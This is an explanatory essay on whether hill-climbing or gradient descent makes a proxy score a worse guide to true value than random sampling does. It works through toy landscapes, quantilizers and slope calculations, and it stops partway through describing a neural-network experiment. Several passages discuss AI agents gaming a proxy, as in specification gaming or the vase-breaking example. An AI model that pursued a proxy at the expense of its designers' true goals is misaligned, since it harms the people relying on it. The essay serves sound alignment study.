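# Toy optimisation problems in which hill-climbing leads from safe solutions to unsafe ones

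## The question: does local search damage a proxy more than random sampling does?

Optimisation is the search, among many possible solutions, for one that scores well on some measure. In machine learning, a solution is usually a setting of the numbers inside a neural network, and the usual search method is gradient descent, which repeatedly changes all those numbers slightly in the direction that improves the measure fastest. The measure is rarely exactly what the designers want. They choose it because a computer can calculate it, and they hope that a high score and a good result go together. Researchers in AI safety study how that hope fails. One of their questions is whether improving one solution by small steps makes the score a worse guide to what the designers want than drawing solutions at random and keeping a good one does.

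### The terms, in a bakery

Suppose a baker wants bread that people enjoy, but chooses between recipes by the height of the loaf because height is quick to measure. Height is the proxy score, U, which the search raises. Enjoyment is the true value, V, which the baker wants but does not measure. Some recipes are unsafe because they leave the middle of the loaf raw and make customers ill. The others are safe, but the baker cannot tell which are which by measuring height.

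A recipe is a short list of numbers, such as grams of yeast, grams of water and minutes in the oven. Two recipes are neighbours if they differ by one small change, such as a gram of yeast or a minute of baking. The recipes, the height of each loaf and the neighbour rule together form a landscape, with U as the altitude. A baker who hill-climbs starts from some recipe, tries its neighbours, moves to one that gives a taller loaf, and repeats this until no neighbour does better. Methods of this type are called local search. Gradient descent is the continuous form; it lowers an error instead of raising a score, but the two are equivalent.

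A baker who samples opens a cookbook at random pages, bakes those recipes, and either keeps the tallest loaf or stops at the first one above some height. Each draw is independent of the earlier ones, so it doesn't matter which recipes are neighbours. If 950 of the book's 1,000 recipes bake through, the safe recipes have a volume of 0.95, which is the probability that one random draw lands among them. The basin of a recipe is the set of starting points from which hill-climbing ends at that recipe. Volume and basin size can differ greatly. A single recipe has a volume of 0.001, yet hill-climbing from 600 of the 1,000 recipes might end there.

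Among ordinary recipes, a loaf's height is a fair guide to its quality, since a flat loaf is usually a failed one. Height is a worse guide among the very tallest loaves, because a baker can get extra height by using far too much yeast. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking the true goal once someone optimises it. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about British monetary policy in 1975, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave it its popular form, that a measure which becomes a target is no longer a good measure. The reference entry *Goodhart’s Law* attributes the failure to an optimiser working on the whole of a proxy that only partly describes the real goal.

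*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) narrows the idea to cases where optimisation makes the statistical relationship between goal and proxy collapse, and separates four mechanisms. In the regressional case, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise values. This happens with any inexact measure. In the extremal case, selection pushes into a region where the old relationship no longer holds, as with the yeast. In the causal case, the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between measure and goal, and in the adversarial case, another agent with different goals breaks it.

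For the first two mechanisms, Manheim and Garrabrant use a simple model of selection in which a regulator picks a threshold c and permits every state whose proxy score is at least c. States in this model have no neighbours, and it doesn't matter how a permitted state is reached. In a footnote, they mention other kinds of selection pressure, including evolution, where each generation starts from the survivors of the last, but set them aside as unnecessary for the basic dynamics. Evolution is close to a local search, and Garrabrant later asked, more or less, whether it was safe to set such methods aside.

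### Garrabrant's question

In 2019 Garrabrant posed this as an open question to other alignment researchers. He wrote that when he thought about optimising for U, he often pictured either drawing points until one has a large U or drawing a fixed number of points and taking the best. Optimisation can then be measured in bits. A search applies n bits of optimisation if it does as well as the best of 2ⁿ draws, so ten bits means the best of 1,024 and twenty bits the best of about a million. He suspected that sampling was a poor model of most real optimisation, and of gradient descent in particular. But he allowed that it might be a good model of many methods, in which case they could all be compared in bits.

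His practical worry was about approaches to AI safety that model humans to learn what humans value. He compared two ways of designing a rocket.

In procedure A, an advanced AI system produces designs that do well on human-written specifications, and someone draws designs from the system until a human approves of one. In procedure B, engineers first build a very accurate model of a human. The AI system then optimises designs for both the written specifications and the modelled human's approval, and someone again draws designs until a real human approves of one.

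Both procedures end with a person approving a design. In A, that person's judgement is new evidence, because the search did not optimise for it. Garrabrant compared it to a test set, the data that machine-learning researchers keep out of training so they can check the finished system. A system trained on its test set will pass the test whether or not it has learned anything general. Procedure B has a similar problem, because its search shaped the design to win approval, which makes the approval weaker evidence. Garrabrant distinguished two ways this could go wrong. The modelled human's approval might differ from the real human's, which he considered the more benign failure. Or real approval might differ from real value, and then people would happily approve a rocket they ought to reject.

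He suspected that human approval is a good proxy for value when someone samples plans, even a great many, but a bad one when local search picks the plan. Adversarial examples strengthened this suspicion. These are inputs, such as slightly altered photographs, that make an otherwise accurate classifier give a wrong answer. He was not sure of any of this. Finding a rocket that people would approve by sampling might take so many draws that procedure A would be just as dangerous, and he thought he might be failing to grasp how many.

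One respondent shared the intuition but gave a different reason: local search is a much stronger optimiser, so it would deliver a plan with very high approval where sampling would deliver one that barely passed. If procedure B also ended in a barely approved plan, the respondent would worry about the two procedures equally. Another reply doubted that anyone would carry out procedure A as described, since after a few bad rockets the engineers would stop drawing and repair the specifications. That is a fair point about engineering, but it doesn't answer the theoretical question. The first objection is more serious because it suggests that the two search methods may differ only in how far they push the proxy, and might do the same damage if they pushed it equally far.

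### The five-step experiment

Garrabrant's proposed experiment can tell those two possibilities apart. It runs as follows.

1. Choose a true function V, which assigns a real number to every point x in n-dimensional space. One can write it down by hand, or use a neural network with random weights or one trained on random data.
2. Choose a proxy U on the same space. One option is U = V + W, where W is a random noise function; another is to train a network to imitate V.
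3. Fix a distribution μ over the points, for instance the normal distribution. Drawing from μ is the random sampling.
4. Build a second distribution μ̂ out of the first. Draw x from μ, then improve it locally, either with k steps of gradient ascent on U or by drawing k further points within a small distance of x and taking the one with the highest U.
5. Keep only those points, from both distributions, whose proxy score falls in a narrow high band between y and y + ε. Compare the average true value of the two groups.

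In symbols, the last step compares

E[ V(x) | y < U(x) < y + ε ] for x drawn from μ

with the same expression for x drawn from μ̂. If the first is larger, local search has respected the true value less than sampling did, at an equal proxy score.

The matched comparison in step 5 answers the objection about strength. A hill-climbing baker may end up with loaves of 20 centimetres where the sampling baker gets 14, and if the taller loaves taste worse, nobody can tell whether the climbing or the extra height caused it. Comparing only loaves between 14 and 15 centimetres controls for height. The second option in step 4 uses no gradients, but like gradient ascent, it stays close to where the search began.

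Matching has a further consequence, which explains why sampling makes such a clean baseline. Suppose someone draws n points from μ and keeps the one with the highest U. Write F(u) for the probability that a single draw scores below u, and suppose that ties do not occur. The density of the kept point at x is then

n · F(U(x))ⁿ⁻¹ · μ(x).

The factor in front of μ(x) depends on x only through its score, so it changes the probabilities of equally scored points by the same proportion. Given its score, the best of a thousand draws therefore has the same distribution as a single draw with that score. The same is true of the first draw above a threshold. The expected true value at score y depends on μ but not on the number of draws.

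Under local search, however, two points with the same score can have very different chances of being found, because many climbs may pass through one and hardly any through the other. If the much-visited points tend to have low true value, local search does worse than sampling at the same score, and if they tend to have high true value, it does better. Garrabrant expected the outcome to depend heavily on the choice of V, U, μ and the local step. He was more interested in how and why those choices matter than in a yes or no answer. Evan Hubinger and Peter Schmidt-Nielsen soon ran a version with small neural networks.

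### The reply and the vase

A commenter objected to the question itself. How readily gradient descent finds unsafe solutions, compared with other algorithms, seemed to them a "fuzzy property of the problem at hand", with no special connection to gradient descent. They briefly described two problems to illustrate this. In the first, "most solutions are safe", but hill-climbing from them leads to unsafe ones with higher utility, so one would expect gradient descent to do worse than a non-local search. In the second, the only thing that can go wrong is that the agent breaks a vase, which allows solutions of higher utility, and one would not expect gradient descent to do worse. "Utility" here means U, the score that the search raises, and not the true value.

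The commenter set the condition that no inner optimisers appear. An inner optimiser is a trained system that itself runs a search, pursuing a goal that may differ from the one its designers trained it on. A learned planner with its own goal could be dangerous for reasons that have little to do with the shape of the landscape. Without such systems, the danger of a solution depends on where it lies and how a search reaches it.

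*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, describes a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room with a vase of water in the way. The reward depends only on the box, so if the vase is in the robot's path, the robot will probably knock it over. The designer could subtract points for knocking over the vase, but rooms also contain electrical sockets and walls, and nobody can list everything a robot might damage. Amodei and colleagues add that an objective covering only one aspect of the environment implies indifference to the rest, so an agent may cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage on the task. Alignment researchers use the vase as a stock example. TurnTrout, in *Worrying about the Vase*, quotes the passage before proposing a way to measure and penalise an agent's impact on its surroundings.

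The commenter did not explain why gradient descent should be no worse here, but an example with invented numbers shows a possible reason. Suppose a route's score is 100 minus the number of seconds it takes. Routes around the vase take at least 12 seconds and so score at most 88, while the straight line through the vase takes 8 seconds and scores 92. If the robot's designers require a score of at least 90, every route that qualifies breaks the vase, whether they find it by hill-climbing or by random sampling. A matched comparison at that score would show no difference between the methods, because the fault is entirely in the proxy.

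The reply ended by asking Garrabrant whether he had an intuition that real-world problems tend to be ones where the first solution with utility of at least X is better under random sampling than under gradient descent. The commenter gave the sampler infinite computing power, which it needs because drawing network weights or rocket parts at random might take longer than the age of the universe to reach a respectable score. A climb that stalls below X produces no answer, so a fair version must also let the climber restart from a new point. With those provisions, the question is nearly the same as Garrabrant's fifth step, but with a threshold instead of a narrow band. The difference is small as long as both methods stop just above X.

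### The inference from a safe majority

The first of the two designed problems challenges the argument that a search will probably find a safe solution because most solutions are safe. We can't always assume that most solutions are safe. Amodei and colleagues expect a random change to an environment that people already like to be very bad more often than very good. But if 990,000 of a million solutions are safe, a single random draw has a 99 per cent chance of being safe.

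People run a search to find a solution that scores well enough, though, not to get a single random draw. Suppose 400 of the million solutions reach the required score X, and 100 of these are safe and 300 unsafe. A random sampler that stops at the first solution to reach X will return an unsafe one three times in four, even without any hill-climbing. The safe majority doesn't prevent this because almost all of the safe solutions score too low to be useful. In the vase problem, which is the extreme case, no solution that reaches X is safe.

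If the two figures are reversed, so that 300 of the 400 high scorers are safe, sampling returns a safe solution three times in four. These counts don't determine a hill-climber's chance of a safe result, which is the share of successful climbs that end at safe solutions and so depends on which solutions are neighbours. Nearly every climb could still end at one of the 100 unsafe high scorers.

In the commenter's sketch, most solutions are safe and hill-climbing ends at unsafe ones, but random sampling held to the same score might end at unsafe ones just as often. To make hill-climbing the more dangerous method, the designer also has to place enough safe solutions at high scores for sampling to find, and choose which solutions are neighbours so that hill-climbing mostly misses them.

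## How to build a problem in which hill-climbing is less safe than sampling

The simplest landscape that fits the commenter's description is a ladder. It has ten settings, numbered 0 to 9, and a random draw picks each with equal probability. Each setting's score is its own number, its neighbours are the numbers just above and below it, and only setting 9 is unsafe. So 90 per cent of the settings are safe, but a hill-climber that starts from any of them moves up one setting at a time until it reaches 9. The ladder and the other numerical landscapes below are invented for illustration and don't come from experiments. Anyone can check the results by counting or simple arithmetic.

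### What goes wrong with the ladder

Climbing to the top of the ladder always ends at the unsafe setting, while a single random draw is unsafe one time in ten. This difference comes from the scores the two methods reach, not from climbing itself. The climber always ends with a score of 9, while a single draw scores 4.5 on average. A sampler that keeps drawing until it gets a 9 also returns the unsafe setting every time.

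Suppose instead that both methods stop at the first score of 5 or more. A climber that starts below 5 climbs to 5 and stops, and one that starts at 5 or above stops at once. Only a start at 9 gives an unsafe result, so climbing is unsafe in 10 per cent of runs. The sampler is equally likely to stop at 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9, so it is unsafe in 20 per cent. At a threshold of 8, climbing is unsafe in 10 per cent of runs and sampling in 50 per cent. With this stopping rule, hill-climbing is the safer method on the ladder until the threshold reaches 9, where both methods always give an unsafe result.

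The sampler does worse because it overshoots the threshold. When the threshold is 5, its accepted scores average 7, while the climber's average 6. Only one setting has each score, so the two methods cannot differ when their scores are equal. Local steps therefore don't explain this result, just as they didn't explain the first. A threshold is a poor substitute for Garrabrant's narrow band when the acceptable scores spread far above it.

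So the ladder shows that more optimisation does harm, but not that local search itself does. The respondent who raised this objection about the rockets in 2019 backed it with a rough estimate. Gradient descent finds good values for the millions of adjustable numbers in an image classifier, which suggested to the respondent that it can apply somewhere between thousands and trillions of bits of optimisation. Finding the top of the ladder takes about 3.3 bits. Even a thousand bits would correspond to the best of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ random draws, a number with 302 digits. If the estimate is anywhere near right, most everyday comparisons between gradient descent and sampling involve solutions with very different scores.

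To test the local steps themselves, a landscape needs safe and unsafe solutions at the same high score.

### A thousand solutions

Take 1,000 solutions, all equally likely in a random draw.

- Ninety are safe, score 10 and have no neighbours.
- Ten are unsafe and also score 10. Each of them stands at the top of its own chain of 90 safe solutions, whose scores rise from 0.1 to 9.0 in steps of 0.1.

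The chains hold 900 solutions, so 990 of the 1,000 are safe. A sampler that draws until it gets a score of 10 is equally likely to end at any of the 100 top-scoring solutions. Ten of those are unsafe, so sampling ends at an unsafe solution 10 per cent of the time.

A hill-climber starts from a random solution. If it starts on one of the 90 isolated solutions, it stays there and gives a safe result. If it starts anywhere in a chain, it climbs to the unsafe solution at the top. The ten chains and their tops make up 910 of the 1,000 starting points, so climbing is unsafe 91 per cent of the time. Both methods finish with a score of exactly 10, so the difference in safety can't come from one of them optimising the proxy further.

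Garrabrant's experiment let the local search run for only k steps, and the landscape gives a simple answer for that case as well. After at most k steps, the climbs that have reached an unsafe top are those that started there or within k places below it, which is 10(k + 1) starting points. The 90 isolated solutions are still 90. Among results with a score of 10, the unsafe share is therefore

(k + 1) / (k + 10).

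With k = 0, this is the sampler's 10 per cent. It rises to 18 per cent after one step, 50 per cent after eight, and 91 per cent after the full 90, so a short local search after a random draw adds some of the risk that a full search adds.

The stopping rule matters even more here than on the ladder. If both methods accept any score of 9 or more, climbing is safer than sampling. Almost every climb stops at the last safe solution before the top, so climbing is unsafe only in the 1 per cent of runs that start on an unsafe solution, while sampling is unsafe in 10 cases out of 110, or about 9 per cent. Raising the required score to 10 makes climbing unsafe in 91 per cent of runs and barely changes the figure for sampling.

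The result doesn't depend on having solutions without neighbours. Each isolated solution can instead have one neighbour, the lowest solution of a chain, with nine isolated solutions attached to each chain. If the lowest solutions of the ten chains are also neighbours of one another, a path joins every solution to every other. A hill-climber of the usual type moves to its best neighbour, so it goes straight from any of these ten lowest solutions to a safe solution with a value of 10. From the rest of each chain, it still climbs to the unsafe top. Climbing is unsafe 90 per cent of the time instead of 91.

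### Basins and volumes

The same calculation works for any landscape. Write pᵤ for the volume of the unsafe solutions that meet the required score, and pₛ for the volume of the safe ones that meet it. Write bᵤ and bₛ for the sizes of their basins, measured as the probability that a climb from one random draw ends in each group. A sampler that redraws until it meets the requirement has odds of pᵤ to pₛ of an unsafe result. A climber that starts again from a new random point whenever a climb falls short has odds of bᵤ to bₛ. Multiplying and dividing by the volumes gives

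bᵤ / bₛ = (pᵤ / pₛ) × (bᵤ / pᵤ) / (bₛ / pₛ).

In words, the odds of an unsafe result under climbing are the odds under sampling times the unsafe solutions' basin-to-volume ratio, divided by the safe solutions' ratio. In the 1,000-solution problem, sampling has odds of 1 to 9. The unsafe top scorers have a volume of 0.01 and a basin of 0.91, so their ratio is 91. The safe ones have a volume and a basin of 0.09, so their ratio is 1. Climbing therefore has odds of 91 to 9. The formula also holds for the ladder, provided that the basins account for the stopping rule. At a threshold of 5, the unsafe ratio is 1 and the safe ratio is 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, so odds of 1 to 4 under sampling become 1 to 9 under climbing.

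The formula shows what to measure, but because it is an identity, it can't predict anything until someone measures the basins. It has no separate term for the 900 low-scoring safe solutions. They affect the result only as starting points, and here all of them are in the basin of the unsafe solutions, so most of the safe solutions make hill-climbing more likely to end at an unsafe one.

Daolio, Verel and colleagues (2011), in *Local Optima Networks of the Quadratic Assignment Problem*, measured basins in the task of assigning facilities to locations so that those with heavy traffic between them are close together. A solution is an arrangement of the facilities, and its neighbours are the arrangements that differ by one swap. With five to ten facilities, the problem was small enough to run a hill-climb from every arrangement, which takes about 3.6 million climbs for ten facilities. Every arrangement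 has the same volume, but the landscapes had many small basins and a few large ones. Evidently, unequal ratios of basin to volume can arise in problems that weren't designed to have them.

In the same landscapes, better solutions generally had wider basins. *Complex-network analysis of combinatorial spaces* (2012) describes the same pattern in NK landscapes, which are artificial problems on strings of bits with adjustable ruggedness. In NK landscapes, the size of a basin grows exponentially with the height of its peak. This pattern alone does not make climbing less safe in a matched comparison, because the peaks compared have the same height. For climbing to be less safe, unsafe peaks must have wider basins than safe peaks of the same height, and solutions in these landscapes are not labelled safe or unsafe.

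Daolio and colleagues' results also show that the required score matters. They compared uniformly random instances with others built to resemble real assignment problems. A climb from a random start was more likely to find the best arrangement in the realistic instances. But when any arrangement within 5 per cent of the best cost was good enough, the random instances became easier than the realistic ones as problems grew. A basin-to-volume ratio measured at one required score may therefore be a poor guide to the ratio at another.

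Iterated local search, a common method for escaping low peaks, does not help a climber avoid the large unsafe basin in the 1,000-solution problem. *Multi-objectivization Relaxes Multi-funnel Structures in Single-objective NK-landscapes* (Tanaka, Takadama and Sato, 2026) describes the method as flipping a few random bits after each climb, climbing again, and moving to the new peak only if it is higher. In the 1,000-solution problem every climb already ends at 10, so no later climb can reach a higher peak and the search stays at the first one it finds. The unsafe share therefore remains 91 per cent however many times the search repeats the climb.

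### A limit on sampling that climbing breaks

Sampling has a guarantee that follows from the definition of conditional probability. Call a solution accepted if it meets the required score. Then

P(unsafe | accepted) = P(unsafe and accepted) / P(accepted) ≤ P(unsafe) / P(accepted),

where all the probabilities on the right are for a single random draw. If one solution in a million is unsafe and one in a thousand meets the requirement, a sampler that waits for an acceptable solution returns an unsafe one at most once in a thousand runs. Nothing about the shape of the landscape can change that.

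In the 1,000-solution problem the limit is 0.01/0.10, or 10 per cent, which is exactly the sampler's failure rate because every unsafe solution scores 10. Climbing fails 91 per cent of the time, about nine times the limit. The proof doesn't apply to climbing because the chance of an unsafe result depends on the basin of the unsafe solutions, which can include any number of safe starting points, however rare unsafe solutions are. The gap is wider in a problem with a million solutions, of which nine are safe, isolated and top-scoring, one is unsafe and top-scoring, and the rest are low-scoring and lead up to the unsafe one. Sampling still fails 10 per cent of the time, but climbing fails in 99.9991 per cent of runs because it succeeds only when it starts on one of the nine safe solutions.

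However, the limit on sampling is often useless. In the earlier example of a million solutions, with 10,000 unsafe and only 400 scoring high enough, the limit is 25, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1. A safe majority protects a sampler only if unsafe solutions are much rarer than acceptable ones.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), based a proposal for safer AI systems on essentially the same inequality. Her "quantilizer" takes a base distribution, such as the actions a person would be likely to perform, and picks at random from the top fraction q of it by expected score, rather than choosing the best action. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the expected cost of picking from the top 10 per cent is at most 10 times that of drawing from the base distribution, and at most 100 times for the top 1 per cent. Carey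 (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the short proof behind such figures. A quantilizer discards the lower part of the distribution and scales up the rest by 1/q, so it picks any one action at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does.

In the 1,000-solution problem, a sampler that draws solutions until one scores 10 is a quantilizer with q = 0.1. It returns each top scorer with probability 0.01, ten times the base rate of 0.001. The hill-climber ends at each unsafe top scorer with probability 0.091, 91 times the base rate.

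To build a counterexample in general, the designer picks any acceptable solution that a search method returns more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, where q is now the probability that a random draw is acceptable. The designer then labels that solution unsafe and all others safe. This makes the method's chance of returning an unsafe solution higher than P(unsafe)/q, which breaks the limit. Any landscape with one sufficiently wide basin works, and the designer doesn't have to change the scores or the neighbours.

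MIRI notes that quantilizers depend heavily on the choice of base distribution, and that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. This is because the increases in probability multiply, so two separate picks from the top eighth can make a particular pair of actions 64 times as likely as under the base distribution. Carey shows that the cost guarantee also requires an upper limit on the part of the true reward that the proxy leaves out. Without that limit, large hidden gains and losses may cancel out in the base distribution, and selection can then keep the losses and discard the gains. A safe-or-unsafe label avoids this problem because it has no hidden gains.

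Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, a car between two hills, a hopping robot and a pinball game, with recorded human play as the base distribution. In all three, reinforcement-learning agents trained on the proxy reached high proxy scores but did badly on the true score, where the quantilizers did better. Only the strictest quantilizer, with q = 0.01, clearly beat simple imitation of the human play, and only on the hopping robot. These results fit the theory loosely at best. The quantilizers were neural networks that only approximated the intended distribution. The agents also reached higher proxy scores than the quantilizers, so, as with the ladder, the comparison can't separate the effect of local search from the effect of a higher score.

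### Other labels and other neighbours

Small changes to the 1,000-solution problem can produce any ranking of the two methods. Swapping the labels on the 100 top scorers makes the 90 isolated solutions unsafe and the ten at the tops of chains safe. Sampling is then unsafe 90 per cent of the time and climbing 9 per cent. Most solutions (910) are still safe, and climbing does better because the chains now lead to safe solutions. Some participants in the 2019 discussion thought real problems would look more like this version.

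A problem of the vase type makes all 100 top scorers unsafe, and both methods then fail every time, whatever the basins look like.

The choice of neighbours matters as much as the choice of labels. With the original labels, ten top scorers are unsafe and 90 are safe, but the 900 low-scoring solutions can be rearranged. If nine of them lead up to each of the 100 top scorers, every basin is the same size and both methods are unsafe 10 per cent of the time. If all 900 lead up to the safe top scorers, ten to each, climbing is unsafe only when it starts on an unsafe solution, which happens in 1 per cent of runs.

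| Version of the 1,000-solution problem | Safe share of all solutions | Unsafe results, sampling | Unsafe results, climbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains lead to the unsafe top scorers | 99% | 10% | 91% |
| Chains lead equally to all top scorers | 99% | 10% | 10% |
| Chains lead to the safe top scorers | 99% | 10% | 1% |
| Original chains, labels exchanged | 91% | 90% | 9% |
| All top scorers unsafe (vase type) | 90% | 100% | 100% |

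The first three rows have the same solutions, scores and labels, and differ only in the neighbour rule. Changing that rule moves climbing from 91 per cent to 1 per cent and does not affect sampling. So the commenter is right that the danger of gradient descent is a property of the problem at hand, as long as the problem includes the neighbour rule. In practice people choose that rule, often without thinking of safety. Daolio and colleagues point out that a different kind of move would have produced a different network of basins in the facilities problem.

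### A large gap that nobody designed

Theorists have found a very similar extreme split outside puzzles, in the binary perceptron, a model from the early study of neural networks. There too, most of the top-scoring solutions are almost unreachable, and nearly every search ends at one of a few others.

A perceptron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results. In the binary version, every weight is either +1 or −1. The problem is to choose n weights that satisfy m constraints, each of which requires the weighted sum of a different set of random inputs to be at or above a fixed level. When the level is zero, large problems almost certainly have solutions if m is less than about 0.83 times n.

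Almost all of these solutions are isolated, meaning that one would have to flip a fixed fraction of the n signs to get from one of them to any other solution. *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* (2026) shows that, with high probability, at most a fraction e^(−c√n) of the solutions have another solution close by, for some constant c > 0. Yet some fast algorithms do solve the problem when there are few constraints. Abbe, Li and Sly (2021) proved in *Binary perceptron* that, in such cases, a rare cluster of connected solutions stretches across almost the whole space, and that an efficient algorithm can find solutions in it.

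It remained open whether algorithms could also find the isolated solutions. *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (Li and Schoenbach, 2026) settled this question for online algorithms, which see the data for one sign at a time and must fix that sign before they see the next. The probability that such an algorithm returns an isolated solution goes to zero as n grows, even if the algorithm has unlimited time and memory. It fails because the signs already fixed are compatible with at most one isolated solution, so it would have to guess each of the last few signs correctly.

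We can now label the isolated solutions safe and the others unsafe, which none of these authors did. A sampler with infinite computing power that draws signs at random until every constraint holds returns an unsafe solution with a probability that shrinks towards zero. Li and Schoenbach mention an online algorithm that almost always succeeds when m is below 0.327n. It almost never returns an isolated solution, so its result is unsafe with a probability that approaches one. The comparison is matched because all the solutions satisfy all the constraints.

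The parallel is limited because an online algorithm is not a hill-climber: it builds a solution piece by piece and never revises it. Like a hill-climber, though, and unlike independent draws, it depends on the order of its earlier steps. Li and Schoenbach cite a weaker result for "stable" algorithms, whose output changes little when the input changes a little. Such an algorithm has at most about an 84 per cent chance of finding an isolated solution. Neither theorem is about gradient descent on a modern network. The choice of which solutions to call safe is also arbitrary, and if the isolated ones were called unsafe, the online algorithm would be the safe choice. The perceptron is still evidence that a method which builds on its own earlier steps can favour a vanishingly small part of the acceptable solutions, even in a problem that nobody constructed to show this.

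### Continuous slopes

Gradient descent works in a continuous space, with no list of neighbours, and there the gap between basin and volume grows with the number of dimensions. Imagine a cone. Its base is the set of all points within distance 1 of a centre, and its height, which serves as the score, falls evenly from 1 at the centre to 0 at the edge:

U(x) = 1 − |x|,

where |x| is the distance from the centre. The points that score at least one half are those within distance one half. They form a copy of the base at half the size, and halving every length in n dimensions multiplies the volume by (1/2)ⁿ. If the base is a flat disc, the top half of the cone by height covers a quarter of it. In ten dimensions it covers 1/1,024.

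Gradient ascent moves straight towards the centre from any point on the base, so every climb reaches the top half of the cone. The basin of the top half is therefore the entire base, and its ratio of basin to volume is 2ⁿ. A sampler needs 2ⁿ draws on average to get equally high, so climbing halfway up this cone is worth about n bits of optimisation. A neural network's landscape is certainly not a cone, but it has millions of dimensions, and the example makes it easier to see how the 2019 respondent could get to thousands of bits or more.

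A continuous version of the 1,000-solution problem needs two hills. A single cone has the same defect as the ladder. All the high-scoring solutions are in the same place, and if the safety label depends only on height, hill-climbing and sampling give identical results at equal scores.

The problem uses two separate copies of the ten-dimensional base, and a random draw is equally likely to land on either. One copy has the cone on it, cut off flat at height one half. The other has a pillar of the same height that rises straight out of level ground. The two flat tops have the same score, and because both have radius one half, they also have the same volume. Only the top of the cut-off cone is unsafe, so more than 99.95 per cent of the space is safe.

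A sampler that draws until it reaches height one half lands on each top equally often, so it is unsafe 50 per cent of the time. A climber that starts on the cone's side of the space always ends on the unsafe top. A climber that starts on the other side has a 1/1,024 chance of starting on the pillar. Otherwise, it starts on level ground with no slope to follow and has to start again. The odds of an unsafe result are 1,024 to 1, so climbing is unsafe about 99.9 per cent of the time.

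The pillar's walls are vertical only for convenience. If they slope outwards slightly, so that the pillar has a radius of 0.51 at the bottom, a gradient climber can climb them and the basin of the safe top grows by about a fifth, but this only reduces the odds to about 840 to 1. The odds would be close to even only if the slopes around the safe top extended almost as far as those around the unsafe one. The designer of this landscape chose how far each slope extends, but with a real proxy, the extent depends on how the true value and the proxy's error each change from one point to the next.

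## Why hill-climbing can follow the proxy's errors

Subtracting the true value from the proxy score leaves the proxy's error, W. At every point x, therefore,

U(x) = V(x) + W(x).

A high score can come from high true value, a large error in the point's favour, or some of each. A sampler and a climber that reach the same score can have very different mixtures of true value and error. A short calculation shows why, if we treat V and W as independent random landscapes, each with an average of zero.

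### Levels and slopes

Among random draws with a score of u, the average true value is

E[V | U = u] = u × var V / (var V + var W),

where the variance, var, measures how widely a quantity spreads around its average. If V and W have equal variances, half of a high score is true value and half is error. The formula is exact when both follow the normal distribution. For other distributions it is only the best straight-line estimate, and it can be badly wrong for the highest scores.

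A climber's mixture depends on slopes. The gradient ∇U is the list of U's slopes in all n directions, and a small step of gradient ascent moves the point by η∇U, where η is a small number. Because ∇U = ∇V + ∇W, the step changes the two quantities by about

change in U = η |∇U|²

change in V = η ∇V·∇U = η (|∇V|² + ∇V·∇W).

In a space of many dimensions, two independent random directions are almost at right angles, so ∇V·∇W is small beside the squared terms. The share of the gain in score that is true value is then about

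|∇V|² / (|∇V|² + |∇W|²).

This is the sampling formula with slopes in place of levels. Suppose the error has the same variance as V, but its hills are a third as wide. The hills are equally tall, so those of the error are three times as steep, and the share is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent. For sampling, the share is still 50 per cent, because the width of the hills does not affect a single random draw.

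As an invented example of a matched comparison, suppose there are 900 dimensions, V and W each have a variance of 1, and the typical slope in each direction is 1/3 for V and 1 for W. Then |∇V|² is about 100, |∇W|² about 900 and |∇U|² about 1,000. The product ∇V·∇W is typically around 10 in size, positive or negative, so the share usually falls between 9 and 11 per cent. A climber that climbs from a typical point, with a score of 0, to a score of 4 ends with a true value of about 0.4 and an error of about 3.6. A sampler needs about 430 draws on average to find a score of 4 or more, but a sampled point that scores 4 has an average true value of 2.

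The climber moves a distance of only 0.13 to get there, because following 900 slopes at once gives a large gain from a short move. The error's slopes change over distances of about 1, so they stay roughly as they were at the random starting point, as the formula assumes. That assumption fails on a long climb. At a peak of U, the slopes of V and W are equal and opposite, and the ratio no longer applies.

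The error must also be smooth enough to have slopes, and the number of dimensions must be large for the ratio to hold in individual climbs and not just on average. With one dimension, V and W slope either the same way or opposite ways. Suppose the slope of V has size 1 and the slope of W has size 3. If they slope the same way, V rises by a quarter as much as U. If they slope opposite ways, V falls by half as much as U rises. For steps with the same η, the average gain in V over the two cases is still 10 per cent of the average gain in U.

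Independence is the most questionable assumption. Without it, the share for a small step is ∇V·∇U / |∇U|², which depends on how the slopes of the error align with those of the true value. If they tend to oppose each other strongly enough, the share is negative and climbing lowers V from the first step.

### Spikes with broad bases

John Maxwell described the same effect in a 2019 answer to Garrabrant. He imagined an error with many narrow spikes on broad bases. Gradient ascent is likely to find the spikes because a climb can start anywhere on a base, while a random draw rarely lands on a narrow top. False successes would then probably outnumber real ones among the high scorers found by climbing, but not among those found by sampling. Like the unsafe hill in the continuous problem, such a spike has a large basin for its volume. Maxwell also noted that a climber mostly follows whichever of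 V and W is steeper at its current point.

He still expected the best few results of a gradient search to have more true value, on average, than the best few of the random draws. V is part of U, so the slopes of U correlate with those of V even where the error is much steeper. He suggested picturing V as a tilted plane covered with the spikes of W. A climb that starts between two spikes is more likely to end on the one higher up the plane. He advised maximising a proxy as far as possible if its error is unrelated to the true value and roughly constant in size, since the very highest scores tend to occur where both V and W are high.

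This is compatible with the matched comparison, because Garrabrant asked how much true value comes with a given score, while Maxwell's prediction was about how much true value a search gains in total. In the 900-dimensional example, the climber gains 0.1 of true value per unit of score, so climbing improves V, but slowly. To match the sampler's 2.0, it would have to reach a score of about 20, assuming the slopes stayed the same. A climber might reach such a score, but no sampler could get near it.

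Maxwell cautioned against assuming that errors have a constant size, because a machine-learning model is likely to make larger errors on inputs unlike its training data. The highest scores might then come from points far outside that data, which a search picks mainly because the error there is large.

### The experiment by Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen

Evan Hubinger and Peter Schmidt-Nielsen wrote their code at a workshop that Garrabrant also attended, and they followed his five steps closely. Both V and U were small neural networks that took ten numbers between 0 and 1 and returned one number in the same range. Each had three hidden layers of ten neurons, and each neuron applied tanh, a smooth S-shaped function.

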